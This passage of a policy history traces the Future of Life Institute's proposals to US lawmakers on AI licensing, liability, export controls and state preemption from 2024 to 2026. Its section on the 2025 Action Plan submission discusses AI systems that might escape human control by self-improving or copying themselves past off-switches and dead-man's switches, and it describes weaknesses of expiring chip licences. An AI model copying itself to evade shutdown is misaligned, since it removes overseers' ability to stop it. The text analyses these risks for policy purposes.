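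FLI also wanted to remove the right to cure, under which a violator could escape any penalty by fixing the problem within 15 days of a notice from the Secretary. If complying costs money, a company is better off waiting for the notice, and many companies would never get one. The 15-day period applies only to two lesser duties: telling users about generative AI, and filing reports on systems that affect matters such as housing and credit. FLI's objection also applies to the bill's rule for critical-impact systems, under which the company would have to report on its remedy within 10 days and the Secretary could impose a penalty only if the remedy was insufficient.

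The maximum penalty for each violation was $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction involved, whichever was greater. FLI expected the first figure to apply often, because some violations involve no transaction. It calculated that $300,000, which Microsoft earns in about 44 seconds, was 0.00014 percent of the company's annual revenue. FLI suggested a percentage of a company's receipts instead. At 7 percent, the top of the EU range, Microsoft's maximum would have been about $15 billion.

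FLI's request to let the Secretary block dangerous releases would have changed the bill most. The bill allowed this only after an intentional violation, which is hard to prove, and a company that honestly reported a serious danger would not have committed one. But FLI overlooked a timing problem. The organisation assessing the system would have had 90 days after finishing its assessment to send the Secretary a report, so if it finished 30 days before release, the report could arrive 60 days after release. A power to block releases would have needed an earlier reporting deadline.

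FLI also proposed adding every general-purpose system more capable than GPT-4 to the critical-impact category. The bill defined a significant risk as a combination of severe, high-intensity, high-probability and long-duration harm, which would exclude an unlikely but catastrophic failure of the power grid. FLI wanted to change the "and" to an "or", as in its filing to NIST.

### The Senate roadmap

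On 15 May 2024 the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, which consisted of Schumer and Senators Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Todd Young, published a "roadmap" based on the Insight Forums. The senators' clearest request was for at least $32 billion a year for AI innovation outside defence, as soon as possible. On regulation, they mostly gave the committees questions to work on, including whether AI needs new liability standards, when the government should require testing before release, and how to define artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with human-level ability across most tasks) and estimate its risks. They favoured rules based on what systems can do and encouraged companies not to release systems that fail industry standards. They did not propose licences or a new regulator.

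The next day Tegmark (2024), in *FLI Statement on Senate AI Roadmap*, welcomed the senators' recognition of the risks from AGI but said that the United States was far behind Europe. FLI set out its complaint more fully on 17 June in *Turning Vision into Action* (Future of Life Institute, 2024). It feared that leaving the work to committees would delay legislation until it was too late, and that the November election would disrupt Congress's priorities. The complaint has some force, since the senators had formed their group because AI "does not neatly fall into the jurisdiction of any single committee". But Schumer had planned from the start for committees to write the bills, and FLI responded by offering them frameworks they could use at once.

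### Four ways to need a licence

FLI wanted developers to get an independent audit and a licence before distributing a general-purpose system that exceeded any one of four thresholds. It offered the figures as examples:

- 10^25 operations in training;
- 100 billion parameters;
- 2 trillion tokens of training data (a token is a word or part of a word);
- a particular score on a test of capability or risk.

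As in Tegmark's Senate statement, the developer would bear the burden of proof. Government or government-accredited auditors could forbid the release. The paper also includes Tegmark's central federal authority and suggests a faster way to set it up. The authority could start inside the Energy or Commerce Department and become more independent later, as the federal cybersecurity agency had done inside the Department of Homeland Security.

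FLI used several measures because developers could game any single one, and any single one would miss some dangerous models as training became more efficient. It set the threshold at 10^25 operations to match the EU AI Act and counted fewer than ten existing systems above it.

Order 14110 and FLI's plan would treat a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations differently. The developer would not have to report it under the order, because that is half the reporting threshold. FLI's plan would require a licence to distribute the model, since its training would exceed FLI's threshold by a factor of five.

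The token threshold has stranger results. Meta's Llama 3 8B, from April 2024, has 8 billion parameters and learned from about 15 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb allows six operations for each parameter and token:

6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^23 operations

This is about a fourteenth of FLI's compute threshold, but the model would need a licence because it exceeds the token threshold more than sevenfold.

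Meta can afford an audit, but a small developer can also train a model on more than 2 trillion tokens. Training a model with one billion parameters on 2.1 trillion tokens takes about 1.3 × 10^22 operations. One server with eight modern AI chips could do this in about 46 days if each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second.

| Model | Training compute | Report under Order 14110? | Licence under FLI's plan? | FLI's liability rule, by compute alone |
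|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical large model | 5 × 10^25 | No | Yes, on compute | Strict liability |
| Llama 3 8B | About 7 × 10^23 | No | Yes, on tokens | Presumption of negligence |
| Hypothetical one-billion-parameter model | About 1.3 × 10^22 | No | Yes, on tokens | Ordinary rules |

FLI wanted to spare smaller developers and assumed they could not afford to train the most powerful systems. That assumption holds for the compute threshold, but smaller developers can afford to reach the token threshold. One reason to count tokens is that a small model trained on a great deal of data can outperform older and much larger ones. FLI could still have covered such models by counting tokens only above a minimum amount of compute, such as 10^24 operations.

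The thresholds would probably also miss one of FLI's own examples of danger, a specialised AI system for drug research that identified 40,000 possible chemical weapons in six hours in 2022. FLI separately proposed that any system officials thought could pose a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threat should have to pass tests in a secure facility before deployment. It also wanted Congress to ban developers from training models on the most dangerous biological research.

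### How quickly a compute threshold ages

Tegmark had conceded in 2023 that developers would come to need less hardware. FLI's lower compute threshold only delays this problem. If developers need a third as much compute each year to reach the same ability, an ability that took 10^25 operations to reach in June 2024 would take 10^24 about two years later.

FLI had anticipated this when it added the other measures. But parameters and tokens, like compute, describe what goes into a model, and better algorithms can make all three misleading. Only a test score measures what the model can do. FLI named no test and acknowledged that no established benchmark could show a model's capacity for dangerous behaviour without extensive further testing. Developers also learn the score only after training. Compute is still useful for deciding before training which developers must prepare for testing, but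 it cannot show that a model below the threshold is safe.

### Who pays for the harm

Licensing is meant to stop a dangerous model before release, and FLI proposed liability rules for harm that happens anyway. Ordinarily, a person who sues for negligence must prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. FLI wanted to change this requirement for general-purpose systems in two steps.

If a model trained with more than about 10^23 operations caused harm, the court would presume that the developer had been negligent unless the developer proved otherwise. FLI reasoned that the developer knows how it tested the model and the injured person does not. For models trained with more than about 10^25 operations, or systems of equivalent capability, liability would be strict, so the developer would pay even if it had taken every reasonable precaution. Specialised systems would stay under the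 law of their own field.

In a footnote, however, FLI explained that its thresholds for the most advanced systems generally combine several measures, not compute alone. A court that applied the footnote to liability could hold Meta strictly liable for Llama 3 8B because it was trained on 15 trillion tokens.

FLI also proposed joint and several liability along the supply chain. If a hospital used a chatbot that a small company had built on a large developer's model, and the chatbot's bad advice cost a patient $1 million, the patient could sue any one of the three for the whole sum. Whoever paid would then have to recover the others' shares. The patient would not have to work out which part of an opaque system failed. But if the developer were bankrupt or out of reach abroad, the hospital or the small company might have to cover the developer's share.

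### Is it "abnormally dangerous" to train a model?

American courts impose strict liability for activities they consider abnormally dangerous, such as blasting. FLI argued that training and providing the most advanced models is similar. It relied on the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of the law, which requires that the activity create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and that it not be in common usage.

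For the first condition, the Future of Life Institute cited a survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Roughly half of them saw at least a 10 percent chance that advanced AI would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The institute added that models develop abilities their developers do not foresee, so developers cannot remove the risk just by being careful. For the second condition, it pointed out that only a few companies can afford to train such models.

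Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, supports the same classification in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Under negligence law, an injured person has to show which reasonable precaution the developer failed to take. That is hard when nobody knows how to make an advanced system reliably safe.

In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid*, a 1990 case about a toxic chemical that leaked from a railway tank car, the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner rejected strict liability because ordinary care could have prevented the leak. He also held that strict liability depends on whether the activity, not the substance, is abnormally dangerous. On that reasoning, training a model in a data centre and releasing it to the public are different activities. Most of the harms FLI described, such as cyberattacks and disinformation,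 happen after release, and a developer can reduce them by testing the model, restricting access or not releasing it.

FLI's evidence on the first condition does not fit its threshold well. The researchers in the survey were judging advanced AI in general, while the threshold of 10^25 operations already covered several models on the market. FLI conceded in the same paper that current models had not significantly helped anyone launch a biological attack. Its argument on common usage is also doubtful. Under the Restatement's commentary, power lines are in common usage even though few companies run them, because they reach almost everyone, and ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023.

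A court in 2024 would probably not have applied the doctrine to every model above the threshold. Weil's argument becomes stronger as models become more capable, especially if one could do damage before its developer released it. But FLI was asking Congress, which can impose strict liability whether or not a court would. Congress could also follow its approach to nuclear plants, which FLI used as a comparison. In 1957 it capped operators' liability and arranged insurance to compensate victims, because companies were reluctant to build plants under the threat of unlimited claims.

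### The House Task Force

Tegmark also took part in a roundtable with the House's bipartisan AI Task Force. The exact date is uncertain, but it was between February 2024, when House leaders created the Task Force, and 17 December 2024, when they received its final report (Office of Hakeem Jeffries, *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report*, 2024). The Hill reported that the Task Force's 24 members had consulted more than 100 experts.

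Tegmark's main concern left little trace in the Task Force's report. *How Congress dropped the ball on AI safety* (2025), from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, complains that the word "catastrophic" appears once in the report's 273 pages, in a footnote. Counting one word is a crude test, since the Task Force could have discussed severe risks in other terms, but the count doesn't suggest that the roundtable changed members' priorities.

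### Two bills for the AI Safety Institute

FLI had more allies on a smaller proposal, an act of Congress to establish the US AI Safety Institute in law. The institute, a part of NIST that worked on testing advanced models, depended on Order 14110, so a new president could close it. An act would make it harder to abolish. On 29 July 2024, 50 groups sent the Senate Commerce Committee a letter supporting such an act, the Federation of American Scientists (2024) reported. Americans for Responsible Innovation led the effort with a technology trade association, and the signatories included FLI, Amazon and IBM. The companies had less to fear from this proposal than from licensing, because the institute would set voluntary standards.

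The Senate's Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act, from April 2024, competed with the House's AI Advancement and Reliability Act. Alexandra Tsalidis and Landon Klein of the Future of Life Institute compared the two bills in *US AI Safety Institute codification (FAIIA vs. AIARA)*, published on 14 November 2024, nine days after Donald Trump won the presidential election.

| Provision | Senate bill | House bill |
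|---|---|---|
| Staff appointments | Up to 30, until 2035 | Up to 15, until 2029 |
| Money | No appropriation; a foundation could take donations | $10 million for 2025 |
| Testing programme | Yes | No |
| Cooperation with China | Barred until China meets its trade commitments | Cautious contact possible |
| Use of companies' information to regulate them | No ban | Banned for federal and state governments |

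FLI found the Senate bill slightly better and hoped Congress would combine the best parts of both bills. It thought neither provided enough staff, since similar bodies need 50 to 75 people. It also contrasted the House's $10 million with the £100 million that Britain's institute received at the start. FLI criticised a Senate amendment that would stop federal agencies from promoting ideas such as equitable AI design, because this might hinder research into political bias in models.

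FLI objected most firmly to the House's ban on using companies' information to regulate them. Under the ban, the government could not use that information to regulate a developer even if the information showed that the developer's model threatened national security. FLI considered the ban unnecessary because companies would provide the information voluntarily and the bill already protected their secrets. But because disclosure is voluntary, a company that expects its test results to bring new rules can stop sharing them, which is the best argument for the ban. An exception for serious security threats would have addressed FLI's main concern and discouraged cooperation less than removing the ban.

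### The letter of 21 November, and what passed

One week later FLI and ten other organisations, including the software industry association SIIA, sent a letter to the leaders of both chambers (SIIA, 2024). With six weeks of the session left, they asked Congress to finish work on bills that committees had already approved. The letter named the two Safety Institute bills, the CREATE AI Act, which would give researchers computing power, and two bills on how the government manages the risks of its own AI.

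The letter contained no request for licences, strict liability or a new regulator. It also did not mention the Thune-Klobuchar bill, although the Senate Commerce Committee had approved it in July (Office of John Thune, *Thune Applauds Passage of Bipartisan AI Bill in Senate Commerce Committee*, 2024). A coalition that included industry groups was unlikely to agree on FLI's June proposals, and Congress had little time to pass anything controversial.

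Congress enacted none of these bills before its session ended on 3 January 2025. AGORA's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024) lists the Senate's Safety Institute bill as defunct. The Commerce Committee formally sent the Thune-Klobuchar bill, with an amendment, to the full Senate only on 18 December (U.S. Congress, *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2024*, 2024), and neither chamber voted on it. Members introduced more than 100 AI bills during the two-year session, by The Hill's count, and most failed. Sponsors would have to reintroduce them in the next Congress, where Republicans held majorities in both chambers.

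## A new administration and a new approach, 2025

On 23 January 2025, three days after rescinding Biden's order, President Trump signed Executive Order 14179. It replaced Biden's goal of safe, secure and trustworthy AI with a federal policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", and called for systems free from ideological bias and "engineered social agendas". Trump gave his advisers 180 days, until 22 July, to write an AI Action Plan, and the White House invited suggestions from the public. Anyone who wanted restrictions on AI now had to explain how they would serve these aims.

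### Van Beek and Kleinman

Jason Van Beek, FLI's chief government affairs officer, wrote its suggestions. He had joined by March 2025, after advising John Thune for 20 years and investigating large technology companies for the Senate Commerce Committee. Thune had become Senate majority leader in January 2025, so Van Beek knew the new leadership well. Michael Kleinman, now head of US policy, was speaking for FLI by October, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Policy and Research*.

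FLI also wrote reference guides for policymakers. *US Federal Agencies: Mapping AI Activities*, from September 2024, covers the executive branch's AI programmes, budgets and regulatory powers. Congressional staff could use it to decide which agency a bill should put in charge, although FLI did not write it only for them.

### Protecting the presidency

In *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan*, Van Beek (2025) began with the president's own interests. He argued that Trump could lose power to an AI system that nobody controls, or to a rival authority that uses a powerful one. He therefore asked for a moratorium on developing systems that might escape human control, including those able to improve or copy themselves. He named Elon Musk, then a senior adviser to Trump, among those who had urged caution, and mentioned that Musk had funded FLI's first research grants.

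The moratorium was narrower than the one in the pause letter, because it depended on the risk of losing control rather than on whether a system was more powerful than GPT-4. But officials would still have had to recognise a dangerous system before anyone had built it, the same difficulty as in Tegmark's Senate plan. Van Beek also did not say whether "self-improvement" meant a model that rewrites itself with no human involved or one that helps engineers write the code for its successor. The second reading would have covered common practice at AI companies.

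He also wanted every advanced AI system to have an off-switch that would halt it automatically if it behaved dangerously. Only a person could restart the system. The most capable systems would need a dead-man's switch, which stops a system unless it keeps receiving permission to run. An ordinary off-switch fails if the monitoring software misses the danger, but a dead-man's switch still stops the system once permission lapses. However, a broken connection could also shut down a system that a hospital or power company relies on. Neither switch would help if a system had copied itself to machines that lacked one.

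Other proposals used the language of Trump's order more directly. Van Beek put a proposed ban on models capable of superhuman persuasion under a heading about ideological agendas. The two subjects have little to do with each other, since a model's bias doesn't determine how persuasive it is. He gave no test for when persuasion becomes superhuman. He wanted the White House to form a council of religious representatives to advise on AI, arguing that about 75 percent of Americans identify with a traditional religion but that religious views are largely absent from the debate. He also proposed that the Secretary of Labor track job losses from AI state by state.

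A whistleblower programme would take confidential reports of negligence, loss of control over AI systems, and ideological bias. In October 2024, FLI had asked BIS, the export-control agency, for a similar channel, but only for national security risks.

Van Beek's proposals relied on existing agencies. They left out the new regulator, strict liability and pre-deployment licences that had been FLI's main requests to Congress nine months earlier. That may have suited an administration that disliked new regulation, but a moratorium and compulsory off-switches would still have been stricter than anything in Biden's order. Van Beek also did not name any existing law that would let a president impose them.

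### Models and chips that need permission

His most detailed proposals concerned exports. NIST would set red lines to identify a small group of models that could enable catastrophic cyberattacks or help terrorists make biological weapons. The government would then restrict exports of those models, including open ones. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration had issued export controls on the weights of the most powerful closed models but exempted open models.

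Ending that exemption would also have changed what companies could do inside the United States, because a developer that posts weights online cannot limit downloads to Americans. The developer would in practice have needed the government's permission to publish a restricted model at all. In its 2024 filings to NIST and BIS, FLI had asked only for evaluation and discussion of the risks of open models.

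The chips running restricted models would need a licence too, an idea that Chaudhry and Klein had sketched in February 2024. It would work as follows:

1. BIS would license clusters of advanced chips above a certain amount of computing power.
2. Authorised servers would regularly send the chips a signal renewing the licence.
3. A chip would disable itself if the renewal did not arrive or if it detected that it was outside its approved area.
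4. A tamper-resistant module would protect the mechanism from the chip's owner.

If each renewal lasted a week, for example, a smuggled cluster would stop working within a week of BIS cutting it off, and BIS would not have to find it first.

But a chip cannot easily detect whether it is running a dangerous model or a weather forecast, so the scheme would cover every large cluster, whatever its purpose. It would also miss small clusters, and although training a leading model takes a very large one, someone who already has the weights may need only a few servers to run it. The licensing servers would be an attractive target, because an enemy that disabled them could shut down much of America's AI. FLI's secure-hardware demonstration had not shown that such a mechanism could survive attacks by a hostile owner.

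### What the Action Plan contained

The White House published its plan on 23 July 2025.

| FLI's request in March 2025 | Earlier FLI requests | Action Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium on systems that could escape control | Pause in 2023; no licences for superintelligence | No; research on control instead |
| Compulsory off-switches | New as a general rule | No |
| Government knowledge of the most advanced systems | Reporting and audits | Partly; testing with companies' cooperation |
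| Stronger antitrust enforcement | New emphasis | No; a review of earlier Federal Trade Commission investigations that might burden AI |
| Ban on superhuman persuasion | New | No; federal buyers to avoid ideologically biased models |
| Council of religious representatives | New | No |
| Tracking of job losses | New | Largely yes |
| Export controls on dangerous models, including open ones | Stricter than in 2024 | No; support for open models |
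| Chip licences that expire | Sketched in 2024 | No |
| Chips that reveal their location | Requested in 2024 | Partly; agencies to explore it |
| Access to the power grid only for companies with good security | New condition; security standards requested in 2023 | No condition; help with security |
| Whistleblower programme | Broader than in 2024 | No |
| Reports of critical security incidents within 72 hours | Broader than in 2024 | No such duty; better planning for incidents |

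The plan included none of FLI's prohibitions. Its closest measures were for gathering information. Federal statistical agencies would study AI's effects on employment, and a new research centre in the Labor Department would analyse them. The two documents differed most on open models, because the plan let developers decide whether to publish weights.

In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, Bullock (2025), a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, welcomed the plan's recognition that the most powerful models may soon pose new national security risks. He also liked the role it gave to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the new name for the AI Safety Institute, which FLI had wanted Congress to establish in law. But he cautioned that the plan's value would depend on what agencies did with it.

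The matches are poor evidence that FLI influenced the plan. The White House had received more than 8,000 submissions, including others with similar requests. Mark Brakel, FLI's director of policy, himself praised Anthropic's proposals for monitoring the labour market.

### Lobbying by FLI and the companies

FLI spent far less on lobbying than the companies it wanted to regulate. Congress.wiki's *Future of Life Institute*, an unofficial compilation of federal disclosures, lists filings totaling about $450,000 through March 2026, with the law firm Dentons as FLI's lobbyist. That total may leave out FLI's earlier work with different lobbyists, which ProPublica's *Lobbying by Future of Life Institute* links to spending and innovation bills from 2021 onward.

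OpenAI spent $260,000 on lobbying in 2023 and $1.7 million in 2024, according to Axios' *2024 tech lobbying in review* (2025). It spent $2.99 million in 2025, according to Issue One's *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*. Its three-year total of about $5 million is eleven times FLI's. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $3.1 million in 2025 alone.

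Lobbying disclosures leave out most research and public campaigning, and FLI does a lot of both. Its total expenses in 2024 were $17.4 million, according to ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*. Andrew Ng has charged that nonprofits invent dangers to raise money, and FLI's tax filings show that it did depend on donors by 2024. Despite the enormous gift it received in 2021, FLI itself had net assets of only $1.2 million at the end of 2023, and contributions made up 99 percent of its revenue in 2024. This gives Ng's charge more force than the 2021 gift suggests, though it does not show that FLI's warnings were insincere.

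In *The White House AI Action Plan*, in April 2025, Brakel told an audience of AI researchers that company lobbyists were distracting Washington from the main risks. His example was OpenAI's push for a tax credit to train heating and ventilation engineers for data centres. He also accused the companies of exaggerating by treating any government action as surrender to China, and of trying to stop states from passing their own laws. This did not surprise him, because the companies answer to shareholders, but he wanted those that warn of massive risks on podcasts to say the same in Washington. He urged researchers to call out hypocrisy sooner than scientists had with tobacco and climate change.

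None of the companies Brakel named appears to have replied publicly. The tax credit is weak evidence, since a company can ask for it and still support safety rules. He had better evidence about state laws, because many companies had warned the White House about a "fragmented" regulatory environment, which he took to mean state action. But he spoke of the companies as a group, and Anthropic soon fit his description poorly. In June its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws.

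### The fight over state laws

That ban was in Trump's budget bill, which the House passed on 22 May 2025 by 215 votes to 214. The ban would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Lawyers call it preemption when federal law overrides state law.

Supporters of preemption argued that a developer trains one model for the whole country and cannot easily make 50 versions, so the state with the strictest law could set the rules for everyone, including people who had no vote there. State legislators had introduced more than a thousand AI bills in 2025, and a small company would find it harder than Google to keep up with them. Some supporters also feared that conflicting rules would slow American companies in their competition with China.

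These are good arguments for a national standard, but the House bill would have removed state rules without replacing them with federal ones. FLI had wanted national rules since 2023, when Tegmark proposed a central federal authority. It objected to preemption because Congress had passed so little, which left the states as the main source of regulation. In October 2025 Kleinman celebrated California's new safety law for advanced AI, the kind of law the ban would have made unenforceable.

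On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill. *Statement* (Jones, 2026), written for FLI, says the Senate rejected preemption, which overstates the result. Senator Ted Cruz, who had led the effort to pass the ban, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed, but he continued to support preemption.

It is also hard to say how much FLI contributed. Republican governors, state attorneys general and child-safety groups all opposed the ban, and Jones emphasises its unpopularity with voters rather than any work by FLI. Lobbying money did not win the ban for its supporters. Minkin calculates in *As Washington Debates Major Tech and AI Policy Changes* that eight large technology companies spent $36 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2025, although that included lobbying on many subjects besides state AI laws.

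Three weeks after the vote, the Action Plan took a milder approach. It recommended withholding AI-related federal money from states with burdensome AI rules but not interfering with "prudent laws". Bullock doubted this would have much effect, because he could find hardly any such money.

In November congressional leaders tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill and failed again. In December Trump signed an executive order setting up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so the task force would have to persuade judges that a law was invalid. Jones's description of the order as "fairly weak" is therefore more accurate than that of Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics and called the order a moratorium on AI regulation.

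### The Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 FLI published a *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably, and strong public support. Scientific consensus is a lower standard than the certainty Tegmark demanded in 2023, so the ban could more plausibly end. But the statement does not specify who would judge the consensus or how much public support would be enough.

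The first signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and President Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Media room*. Bannon's signature suggests that FLI's effort to reach conservatives had some success outside the government.

FLI published the statement with a poll of 2,000 US adults. In the poll, 64 percent thought that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5 percent favoured developing it as fast as possible. The 64 percent includes both people who might accept superintelligence one day and people who never would. The condition "until it is proven safe" is also easy to agree with when a question omits the drawbacks of waiting, such as later medical advances or the chance that another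 country develops it first. The poll is better evidence that Americans want caution than that they want a particular law.

Neither the statement nor the poll was aimed specifically at Congress. The statement doesn't address any legislature or endorse any bill, although only governments could enforce the ban it calls for. The poll was more useful to American legislators because it sampled people who could vote for them.

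### From March to December 2026

On 20 March 2026 the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws. Kleinman called the proposal a "handout to Big Tech" because it lacked meaningful protections. In May FLI responded much more warmly to reports that Trump was considering a group to oversee the testing of powerful models before release (Hardin, *White House working group on AI*, 2026). Aguirre, by then FLI's president and chief executive, found the idea "enormously encouraging" and called Mythos, an Anthropic model with dangerous hacking abilities, a wake-up call. Trump signed an executive order on AI at the start of June. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, dismissed it as partly a rehash of Biden's order (Sen. Mark Warner's office, *Warner Statement on Trump’s AI Executive Order*, 2026). Aguirre welcomed it but objected to its voluntary approach (Future of Life Institute, *FLI President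 on the White House Executive Order*, 2026). He wanted a mandatory review that could block a release, which is close to the licensing FLI had proposed in 2023.

Two days after Warner's statement, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would suspend state laws on AI development for three years and require twice-yearly audits of the leading developers. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Bullis's *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (2026) reported that dozens of AI bills were before Congress by September. In early December 2026 the United States still had no general federal law on advanced AI, and Congress had not preempted the states' laws.
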